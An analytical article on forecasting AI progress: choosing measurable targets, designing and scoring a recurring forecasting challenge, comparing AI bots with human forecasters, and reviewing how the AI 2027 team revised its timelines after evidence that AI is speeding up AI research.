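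The main difficulty for forecasters is that most of the results are shares. Suppose programming makes up 40% of 100 million conversations in one quarter and 30% of 200 million in the next. Its share has fallen, but the number of programming conversations has risen from 40 million to 60 million. A forecaster who wants to know whether programmers are using AI more needs the total number of conversations, which the company may not publish.

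The index also covers only one company's users. If programmers move from Claude to a competitor, the programming share falls even if programmers as a whole use AI just as much. The company uses its own models to sort conversations into categories, so changing the model or the categories can change the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

### Which targets to choose

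The following ranking gives most weight to a clear definition, because a forecaster can still learn from a late result but not from one whose meaning is disputed.

| Rank | Target | Definition | Latency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of US businesses that use AI | Clear while the wording stays the same | Weeks | Government |
| 2 | Share of US employees who use AI daily | Clear, but relies on memory | One or two months | Polling company |
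| 3 | AI revenue in quarterly accounts | Strict, where companies report it separately | About six weeks | Company, under accounting rules |
| 4 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | Clear, but not specific to AI | Months | Government |
| 5 | Severe incidents in the AI Incident Database | Fairly clear with a fixed threshold | Weeks to many months | Independent editors |
| 6 | Companies reporting an effect on profit | Loose, based on respondents' own estimates | Months | Consultancy that advises on AI |
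| 7 | Announced annualised revenue | Varies between companies | Irregular | Company |
| 8 | Shares of use by task | Detailed, but can change | Irregular | Company |
| 9 | All incidents in the OECD's monitor | Loose, with possible double counting | Days | Intergovernmental organisation |

The OECD's incident count ranks last because a rise would be hard to interpret, even though the count is the fastest measure and has an independent source. Reports under SB 53 are not on the list because outsiders will see only yearly totals. Daily AI use is a better choice than use a few times a year, which more than half of employees already report and is a poor guide to how much work AI does.

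The ranking orders targets by how well someone can check a forecast, so a minister may still care more about severe incidents than about any of the four targets above them. Epoch AI suspects that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. For severe incidents, a useful start would be to record both when each event happened and when it became public. After a few years, forecasters would at least know how long the delays are.

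## Running a standing forecasting challenge for AI

An organiser could start a standing challenge for AI with twelve targets, six forecast monthly and six quarterly, most of them clearly defined. This design is an illustration that nobody has tried.

| Monthly targets | Quarterly targets |
|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | Longest METR time horizon at 50% success |
| Best score on a new benchmark with secret tasks | Longest METR time horizon at 80% success |
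| Best score on a new computer-use benchmark | Share of US employees who use AI daily |
| Highest value on the Epoch Capabilities Index | AI revenue in the accounts of named companies |
| Share of US businesses that use AI | Severe incidents dated to the quarter |
| Share of large US businesses that use AI | Time saved on METR's fixed research task |

Entrants forecast the monthly targets 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead and the quarterly targets 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Each entrant therefore makes 360 forecasts a year, which are checked against only 96 outcomes. If the correlation between outcomes were 0.05, those 96 would provide about as much information as 17 independent outcomes.

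On the first of each month, the organisers publish a snapshot of the data, and entrants have until noon on the fourth to submit. All entrants use one file format, as in the ecologists' challenge. Each row gives the target, the date being forecast, a percentile and a value. Five percentiles describe each distribution. The organisers submit their baseline in the same format. They add forecasts to a public archive only after the deadline, so nobody can copy a rival.

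### One target through a full round

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 the best score on the Remote Labor Index is still the 41.3% from November, and entrants forecast the best score on 4 April. The baseline extends the trend on the logit scale, where the odds of success had grown by about 29% a month up to November. If the trend line starts on 4 January, three months at that pace would raise the odds from 0.70 to 1.51, which is a score of 60%. Starting it in November, when Anthropic published the record, would give about 70%, so the organisers have to say in advance where it starts.

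One entrant expects slower progress, and her median is 52%. In April the best score turns out to be 55%. The organisers calculate a penalty for each percentile:

penalty = 2τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

Here τ is the percentile as a fraction, q is the value the entrant gave for it and y is the result. At the 90th percentile, a result above the stated value incurs nine times the penalty per point of a result below it, so entrants do best by stating a value they think the result has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The penalty approaches the CRPS when averaged over many evenly spaced percentiles.

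| Percentile | Entrant's value | Penalty | Baseline's value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 43 | 2.4 | 46 | 1.8 |
| 25th | 46 | 4.5 | 52 | 1.5 |
| 50th | 52 | 3.0 | 60 | 5.0 |
| 75th | 58 | 1.5 | 68 | 6.5 |
| 90th | 66 | 2.2 | 76 | 4.2 |
| Average | | 2.7 | | 3.8 |

Her skill is 1 − 2.7/3.8, or about 0.28. If the best score had been 60%, her penalty would have been 4.5 and the baseline's 2.8, so a five-point difference on one benchmark would have made her forecast worse than the baseline.

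The organisers save a copy of the official results on 18 April, take objections for a week and publish final scores on 25 April. By then the forecaster has also submitted her February, March and April forecasts, so May is the first round in which she can use what she learned from this round.

### Rules drawn from questions that went wrong

AI Digest asked a yes-or-no question about a higher risk level for persuasion, which the median forecaster thought 40% likely. The question had no answer after OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, as Epoch AI reports. Every question should therefore state what happens if its source disappears. Organisers can void the question, as Metaculus did with 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. But a company may drop a measure just when the result would be awkward, so voiding can remove some of the most informative cases. A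 question like the one on persuasion would be better with a third possible answer, "OpenAI no longer uses this category", so that forecasters who saw the change coming would get credit for it.

Late corrections, like the one to the OSWorld outcome, need a rule too. Checking a second source might not have helped, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives the old figure of 66.3%. Organisers should name one source and the date they will read it, allow a short period for corrections, and then fix the ranking. They can store later corrections beside the original figure so researchers can recalculate the scores.

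The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 was an average over only five of the seven problems. The average for all seven would have been 0.95 if the model had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, or 1.32 if it had scored 1.8 on each. The median forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been too high or too low. A question about a benchmark should specify how many tasks a result has to cover, and whether the organisers will wait for a complete result or void the question if it covers fewer.

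One of LEAP's questions had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer to the survey's question is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

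The institute corrected its report after two readers pointed out the mistake, but it couldn't repair the answers, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. The institute had a good reason for the complicated wording, because people can count votes in 2030 but may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Organisers who need a countable substitute like this should ask separately for the belief they care about, and report each answer in the words of its question. They should also test new questions on a few people and ask them what their numbers mean.

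All entrants also need the same deadline, because people who answered AI Digest's survey after the o3 announcement knew more than those who answered earlier. The organisers also updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, but 8th of the 138 people who answered before the announcement.

### Who would make the forecasts

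Experts may know which models are nearly finished and which benchmarks have faulty tasks, but their time is expensive, and many of them work for the companies whose results they would be forecasting. Superforecasters usually have fewer conflicts of interest, though in the 2022 tournament AI progress surprised them more than it surprised experts. Statistical models cost almost nothing to run and apply the same rule every time, but a trend line can't incorporate a company's announcement that it will release a model next week. AI systems can use such announcements because they can read the news before every forecast.

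Two continuing projects compare AI systems with skilled people, mostly on general questions about politics, economics and other subjects. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, people enter bots that use language models to research and answer questions. In spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half, which left people little time to help their bots. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

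For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Season | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
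| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams had been equally good in the summer, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots could have been clearly worse or a little better. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Still, the bots have nearly closed a large gap in about a year. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

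The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as economic series. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

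The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, so the institute had to compare them with AI systems on different questions, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a two-year-old measurement of human ability. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists the old data among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another concern, that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

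On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether 527 entries improved on this price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by copying it, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

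In an AI challenge, most entrants would probably also start from the organisers' trend forecast. The organisers should therefore rank that forecast alongside the entries, so that everyone can see who improved on it. They should also publish unadjusted scores. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published ForecastBench score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale had shifted as the pool of questions grew harder.

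### What cheap forecasts would change

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to study a problem. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, those near the top of its ranking were spending about $1.40 a question. At that price, a bot could forecast 1,000 targets at four lead times every month for about $67,000 a year. Organisers could then cover individual industries, countries and types of incident that no human panel would have time for. They could also repeat every forecast each week to see how quickly it changes in response to news.

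Using bots to make more forecasts wouldn't produce more outcomes to check them against. Someone would still have to measure the 1,000 targets, and a single new model could change the results for hundreds of them at once. The bots' errors would also be correlated, because many bots rely on the same few language models. In a survey after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-scoring bot makers outside Metaculus who replied all said they used recent versions of GPT-5. If these models underestimate progress, ten bots built on them will probably underestimate it too.

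They may well underestimate AI progress. Alexander describes AI as an exception to the recent success of automated forecasting, because the best people and AI systems have both underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem before the end of the year, and it has since solved one. A bot's good record on elections and petrol prices is therefore weak evidence about its forecasts of AI, which an AI challenge would test directly.

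When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how many incidents there will be if a certain law passes, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved since then but are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

For now, the challenge should admit all four kinds of forecaster and publish each group's results separately. Bots could forecast everything, while people could concentrate on the twelve main targets and on cases where the bots disagree with the trend.

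### Hosts and money

A research institute could start a challenge soonest, because the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus already have forecasters, software and experience writing questions. Their weakness is funding, since research grants usually last only a few years and a challenge becomes more valuable the longer it runs.

A government AI institute could offer steadier funding and might persuade companies to share measurements early. But ministers might dislike a forecast that makes their policy look inadequate, and a new government could close the project. The US government has funded forecasting without running the forecasts itself. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored four large geopolitical forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 and supported five university teams. That programme was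 meant to discover good methods and ended after four years, so a standing challenge would need a funder willing to keep paying after the research is finished.

A consortium could combine these advantages. Several governments and foundations would share the cost, a research institute would run the rounds, and a separate committee would rule on disputed outcomes. A consortium would take longer to set up, and its members might argue about targets, but no single funder could end the challenge or remove an embarrassing question.

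AI companies could supply data and enter forecasts, but they shouldn't choose the targets, rule on outcomes or provide most of the money. Any company that does contribute should commit money to a common fund for several years at a time, so that it couldn't threaten to withdraw after a bad quarter.

The forecasts needn't cost much. Thirty people each spending three hours a month at $100 an hour would cost $108,000 a year. Measurement could cost more, especially if the organisers had to pay for a benchmark run because nobody had tested a new model in time.

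### Rewards that keep forecasts honest

Organisers could pay each entrant a fixed fee, adding a set amount for every point by which they beat the baseline and deducting the same amount for every point by which they fall short. Because this payment is linear in a proper score, entrants still earn the most, on average, by stating their real beliefs. The fee has to be large enough to cover the deductions from a bad round, because if payments stopped at zero, an entrant with little left to lose would have a reason to gamble.

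A challenge can offer rewards other than money. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, offered every participating team co-authorship of a paper about the results. The ten best teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. A standing challenge could require the same once a year so that others could reuse the best methods.

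### People with inside information

Some forecasters will know a model's score before it is public, and others will be able to change it. Prediction markets already have this problem. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on these markets, according to a Wired report cited by S&P Global (2026). A Google employee faces an insider trading case involving prediction markets, and Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* discusses how far US law extends to foreign trading.

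In March the prediction market Polymarket listed three kinds of forbidden trading: trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting on an outcome one can influence (Fortune, 2026). Such rules are hard to enforce. S&P Global notes that platforms can't identify insiders unless their trading looks obviously suspicious, for example because they never lose a bet.

A challenge with small rewards gives people less reason to cheat, and it can treat insiders differently than a market does. An employee who has seen the next model's results might produce the most accurate forecast, which would be useful to the public. But ranking that forecast would reward access instead of skill, and publishing it could breach the employee's contract. Entrants should therefore declare their employer and any financial interests. Employees of an AI company could, with its permission, forecast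 targets whose outcomes might depend on its products, but their forecasts would appear only in a separate, unranked list.

Forecasters who can influence an outcome need stricter rules. A manager could move a record from one quarter to the next by releasing a model on 2 April instead of 30 March. METR's staff decide which models to test and when, so they shouldn't forecast METR's time-horizon results at all. Organisers can also avoid questions that one person can easily settle. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has warned that bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event carry a higher risk of manipulation, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A question about whether a chief executive will use the word "superintelligence" in a speech carries the same risk. The share of businesses that use AI is much harder for any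 one person to change.

### Parts that already exist

Several projects already do part of this work. Some concentrate on AI forecasters or AI progress. Another, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), presents dated forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side.

| Project | What it already provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Suitable AI targets and a public ranking | More than one round a year |
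| LEAP | A large panel that answers every month | Regular repetition of the same questions |
| FutureEval | Bots and skilled people on the same questions | A focus on AI and fixed targets |
| ForecastBench | Frequent rounds, automatic scoring, public data and code | A focus on AI, and ranges for numbers |
| Stanford competition | Baselines and published code | Future outcomes, since entrants predict answers that systems have already given |
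| Bright Line Watch | Experts, a crowd and AI systems in one place | The same dates and questions for every group |

ForecastBench planned to add questions with ranges in autumn 2026, which would fill one of these gaps. None of the projects combines repeated forecasts of the same AI quantities, several fixed lead times and a published trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute could provide much of this by asking its panel the same dozen questions every quarter and letting bots answer them too. The organisers would also need those who measure the outcomes, such as METR, to agree to publish results on known dates.

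## Updating forecasting models after each round

After scoring a round, forecasters have to decide what to change. In the bookkeeping example, the forecaster expected a record of about 52% and the result was 61%. If a better system already existed on 1 January but nobody had tested it yet, she should correct her estimate of the present state and can leave her method alone. If the record was rising faster than she assumed, one of the parameters (the numbers in her model) is wrong. Or the model's structure may be wrong. She drew a straight line, but if AI systems have begun helping to build their successors, no quarterly rate would make a straight line fit for long.

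If the forecaster raises her starting value, all her later forecasts rise by about the same amount, but if she raises the rate, her forecast for a year ahead rises four times as much as her forecast for next quarter. So if she mistakes an outdated starting value for a faster rate, her forecasts will be too high, and the error will grow the further ahead she forecasts.

### Combining a forecast with a measurement

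Data assimilation corrects the estimate of the present state. Suppose a model estimates that AI currently makes a company's software engineers 2.0 times as fast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new study measures a speed-up of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight on the measurement is

weight = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.735

The updated value is 2.0 + 0.735 × (2.6 − 2.0) = 2.44. Its standard deviation is √(0.265 × 0.25) = 0.26, lower than either source's. The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that neither source is biased.

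The forecaster then runs the model forward from 2.44. If it predicts a rise of 0.4 by next quarter, give or take 0.4, the new forecast is 2.84 with a standard deviation of 0.48. She is almost as uncertain as she was before the last study, so an equally good study next quarter would again get a weight of about 0.72. If her model could predict the rise to within 0.1, the weight would be only 0.46. A forecaster with an accurate model should therefore revise her forecast less after each new result.

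Forecasters can easily give a measurement too much weight. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. If the measured speed-up of 2.6 came from a survey with a standard deviation of 1.0, the measurement's weight would be 0.2 and the updated value would be 2.12. Repeating the survey wouldn't remove the bias if staff exaggerated by the same amount each time.

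### Correcting a persistent bias

Weather models also make some errors repeatedly. A model may forecast temperatures that are too low in a particular valley because its grid is too coarse to represent the valley. Statistical corrections like those the US service introduced in 1973 can reduce such an error without a finer grid. In the simplest version, forecasters fit a line to past forecasts and outcomes:

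corrected forecast = a + b × model forecast

The same method could correct a model of AI progress, but it is risky with so little data. Suppose a model predicted quarterly gains of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on a benchmark, and the actual gains were 3, 14, 7 and 20. The best-fitting line has a = −4.4 and b = 2.2, so it turns the model's next prediction of 9 points into 15.4. A line fitted without the last quarter would give 11. Weather services can fit their corrections to thousands of days, so one unusual day hardly changes them.

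With so few quarters, correcting for only part of the 4-point average miss is safer. The individual misses varied by about 6 points, so the average of four has a standard error of about 3. If the forecaster thought beforehand that the model's bias was probably within about 3 points of zero, the data assimilation formula gives the average miss a weight of one half. She should therefore add 2 points, which makes the next forecast 11.

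Todd suggests a rough correction for forecasts by the leaders of AI companies. When they said something would happen in six months, a better estimate would have been six to 18 months. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, so the same correction would have made their forecasts worse. Todd derived the correction from the same 18 months of results that it describes, so it still needs to be tested on new results.

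### Splitting an error by source

A forecaster can also work out where her uncertainty comes from. She runs her model many times while varying one source of error and holding the others fixed, then repeats this for each source. The bookkeeping forecaster's 80% range of 45% to 66% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points, which might break down like this:

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance |
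|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| Drivers, such as computing power | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Parameters, such as the rate of growth | 6 | 36 | 56% |
| Structure | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| Chance | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| Total | 8 | 64 | |

If the sources are independent and roughly normal, her best guess is that each source's share of the actual miss equals its share of the total variance. About five of the nine points would then come from the parameters. Halving the uncertainty about the parameters would lower the total standard deviation from 8 to 6.1, while halving the uncertainty about the starting value would lower it only to 7.8. She should therefore pay for runs of older systems, which would show the past rate of growth more clearly, before paying for faster tests of new ones.

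The largest source of forecast error can change with lead time. An error in the growth rate builds up every quarter, while an error in the starting value of a straight line stays the same size. Drivers can also become less reliable at longer lead times, as the weather forecasts did in the ecologists' lake models.

Structural error is the hardest to estimate because forecasters can't vary an assumption they haven't noticed. Comparing models built on different assumptions gives some idea of its size, but the models may all share the same mistake.

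### How the *AI 2027* team graded its scenario

The AI Futures Project is one of the few groups that forecast AI, grade the results and revise their model several times a year. Its members compare actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. If something took a year to change by as much as it does in six months in the scenario, its pace is 0.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got their February 2026 figure of 65% by averaging over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They preferred categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result.

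In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method, and used 75% as its working figure. That isn't clear evidence of faster progress, because the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, and scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen more slowly than in the scenario. The forecast date for full automation of coding depends on this figure, and is mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace but early 2028 at 60%.

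One grade was affected by an error in the curve published with the scenario. By February, METR's time horizon at 80% success had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace that the team's model actually implied. The fair grade for the published forecast is 0.66, since readers saw that curve, but revisions to the model should use 1.04. Slowing the model to match 0.66 would have introduced a new error into its forecasts.

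The pace was much lower for the speed-up that AI gives to software research, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe the trial but do not say it was the reason for their revision. In July 2025, however, Lifland moved his AGI forecast later, and his list of reasons includes "downlift", which probably refers to the trial.

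This was an error in the starting value that looked like slow growth. Suppose the speed-up was expected to rise from 1.25 to 1.5 in a year under the scenario, but actually rose from 1.0 to 1.25. The increase was as large as expected, but anyone who compared the final value with the scenario's starting value would conclude that the speed-up had not grown.

### Four forecasts in eleven months

The AI Futures Project defines full coding automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates changed as follows:

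| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Data on speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | Much earlier | Much earlier | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December dates were part of a longer move towards later forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Lifland added two of those four years after seeing intermediate results from the new model, so they reflect a change in model structure at least as much as new data.

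In April the main change was to a parameter, the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full coding automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. Reaching one year takes 1.6 fewer doublings than reaching three, so at four months per doubling, this judgement alone brings the forecast date for full coding automation forward by about six months.

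By August the team had concluded that it was unclear what time horizon full coding automation corresponds to, if any. It added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. In a simple version of the latter, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo thought coding would be fully automated at a speed-up of about 20, and his median estimates were a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on what one puts in:

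| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Date of full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Changing only the estimate of the present speed-up can move the date by about two and a half years, so better measurements of it would be especially valuable. The highest and lowest estimates are not very credible. Staff probably exaggerate the speed-up, and METR thought its own result was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.

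All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before he chose his inputs for the full model. He also set his final forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60% because the estimate seemed overconfident.

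### The November surprise

On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic that attributed perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's faster assumptions.

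The forecasters now focused on a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put only a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. An AI that could replace a research team could presumably also do the team's coding, so their dates for full coding automation must have moved earlier too.

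The team updated the model by keeping only the simulations that matched the speed-up of 1.7. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027. Like data assimilation, this filter corrects the present state and the parameters together, but it leaves the model's structure unchanged. Because so few simulations matched the evidence, those that did may have matched it for the wrong reasons. The dates became later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusions.

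The forecasters treated METR's estimate as much more reliable than their own model. Suppose the August model had predicted a speed-up of 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which implies just under a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's evidence has a standard deviation of 0.4, it gets a weight of 0.28, and the updated speed-up is only about 1.4. Moving all the way to 1.7 makes sense only if the surprise also showed that the model had been far too confident. That is quite possible, since a sound model would rarely miss by this much.

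METR's evidence was uncertain too. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Learning or overreaction

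AI forecasts other than this team's have also swung widely. Wiblin (2026) describes how the expected arrival of transformative AI moved much closer in early 2025, then further away than before in the second half of the year, and asks whether mood, confusion or real surprises caused the shifts.

The team has defended its changes as responses to evidence that could have pointed either way. It also says some newspapers exaggerated an earlier change by comparing the most likely year in an old forecast with the median year in a new one. The two years can be several years apart even in the same forecast, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it.

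Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study, also took the findings very seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her reading, Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now argues that they concern the automation of AI research and don't show how soon a superhuman researcher would lead to AI that beats top experts at everything else. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would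 rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

Another dispute is about what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli says that it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. In the formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

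labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and the company also doubles their computing power, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Forecasters need to separate the two contributions to judge whether the acceleration can continue, because a company may find it harder to keep doubling its computing power than to use a better model. This applies even if AI caused the rest of the acceleration indirectly, by making more experiments worthwhile.

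In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people are catching up with evidence they should have accepted months ago. If so, the large change in November partly reflects earlier changes that were too small.

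The forecasters' past revisions offer a weak test of these views. If people respond to evidence correctly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Overreaction tends to produce reversals, while underreaction produces several moves in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later four times from January 2025 to January 2026, then moved it earlier in his next three updates. The runs suggest underreaction and the reversal suggests overreaction, but seven revisions are too few to decide between them.

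A better test would be to keep the August and November models running unchanged and have both forecast the same near-term quantities. ECMWF used an unchanged model in a similar way to separate better methods from easier weather. For each quantity, the team could calculate how much of the update the result justified:

justified share = (result − August forecast) / (November forecast − August forecast)

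Suppose the August model predicts a speed-up of 1.3 for next spring, the November model predicts 2.2, and the result is 1.8. The forecast rose by 0.9, but a rise of 0.5 would have matched the result, so the justified share is 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. An average near 100% over many quantities would suggest that the team had updated by the right amount. A much lower average would suggest overreaction, and a higher one underreaction.

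The test should include revenue, independent measurements of speed-up and real work inside AI companies, where Naam found much slower growth than benchmarks implied. If the team used only benchmarks, the November model could pass while exaggerating how quickly AI is taking over research. The team would need several quarters of results but could start with the next quarter's data. The results would still be useful if a deliberate slowdown later made the forecasts for 2027 impossible to score.

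## Where AI differs from weather and ecosystems

New evidence overturned the AI Futures Project's August model after only three months. Weather models also make bad forecasts, but the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, while AI forecasters have to check whether the processes they are modeling have changed. They also face four other difficulties that weather services mostly escape. People may react to a forecast and so change the outcome. Companies keep their strongest models private. A few companies determine most of the results. And someone who forecasts the next quarter well may not forecast the next decade well.

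### When old relationships stop holding

AI progress depends on new methods, such as the reasoning models that companies introduced in late 2024, and AI now does a growing share of the research that produces them. If someone spends two years estimating how scores respond to computing power, the relationship may have changed by the time she finishes.

In *Transferability of ecological forecasting models to novel biotic conditions*, the ecologists Dumandan, Simonis and colleagues tested what happens to a model in this position. They used an experiment in the Arizona desert where researchers have counted rodents every month for over 40 years. Each plot is 50 metres square and fenced. Some fences have large gates that let in every species, and others have small gates that keep out kangaroo rats, the dominant seed-eaters. All the plots have the same weather, so the researchers could isolate the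 effect of removing one group of animals.

For each of two species of pocket mouse, they fitted a separate model to each of the two kinds of plot. Each model predicted a month's count from the previous month's count, the count a year earlier, the temperature and the rainfall. They fitted it to five years of data, then used it to forecast the next 12 months on its own kind of plot and on the other kind. They repeated this from 45 starting points for one species and 48 for the other.

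Models for Bailey's pocket mouse generally became less accurate when applied to the other kind of plot, and the loss grew with lead time. Models for the desert pocket mouse did about as well on either kind, probably because of competition. Without kangaroo rats, Bailey's pocket mouse becomes the dominant species and can respond more freely to rain and temperature. The desert pocket mouse faces a stronger competitor on both kinds of plot, either kangaroo rats or Bailey's pocket mouse.

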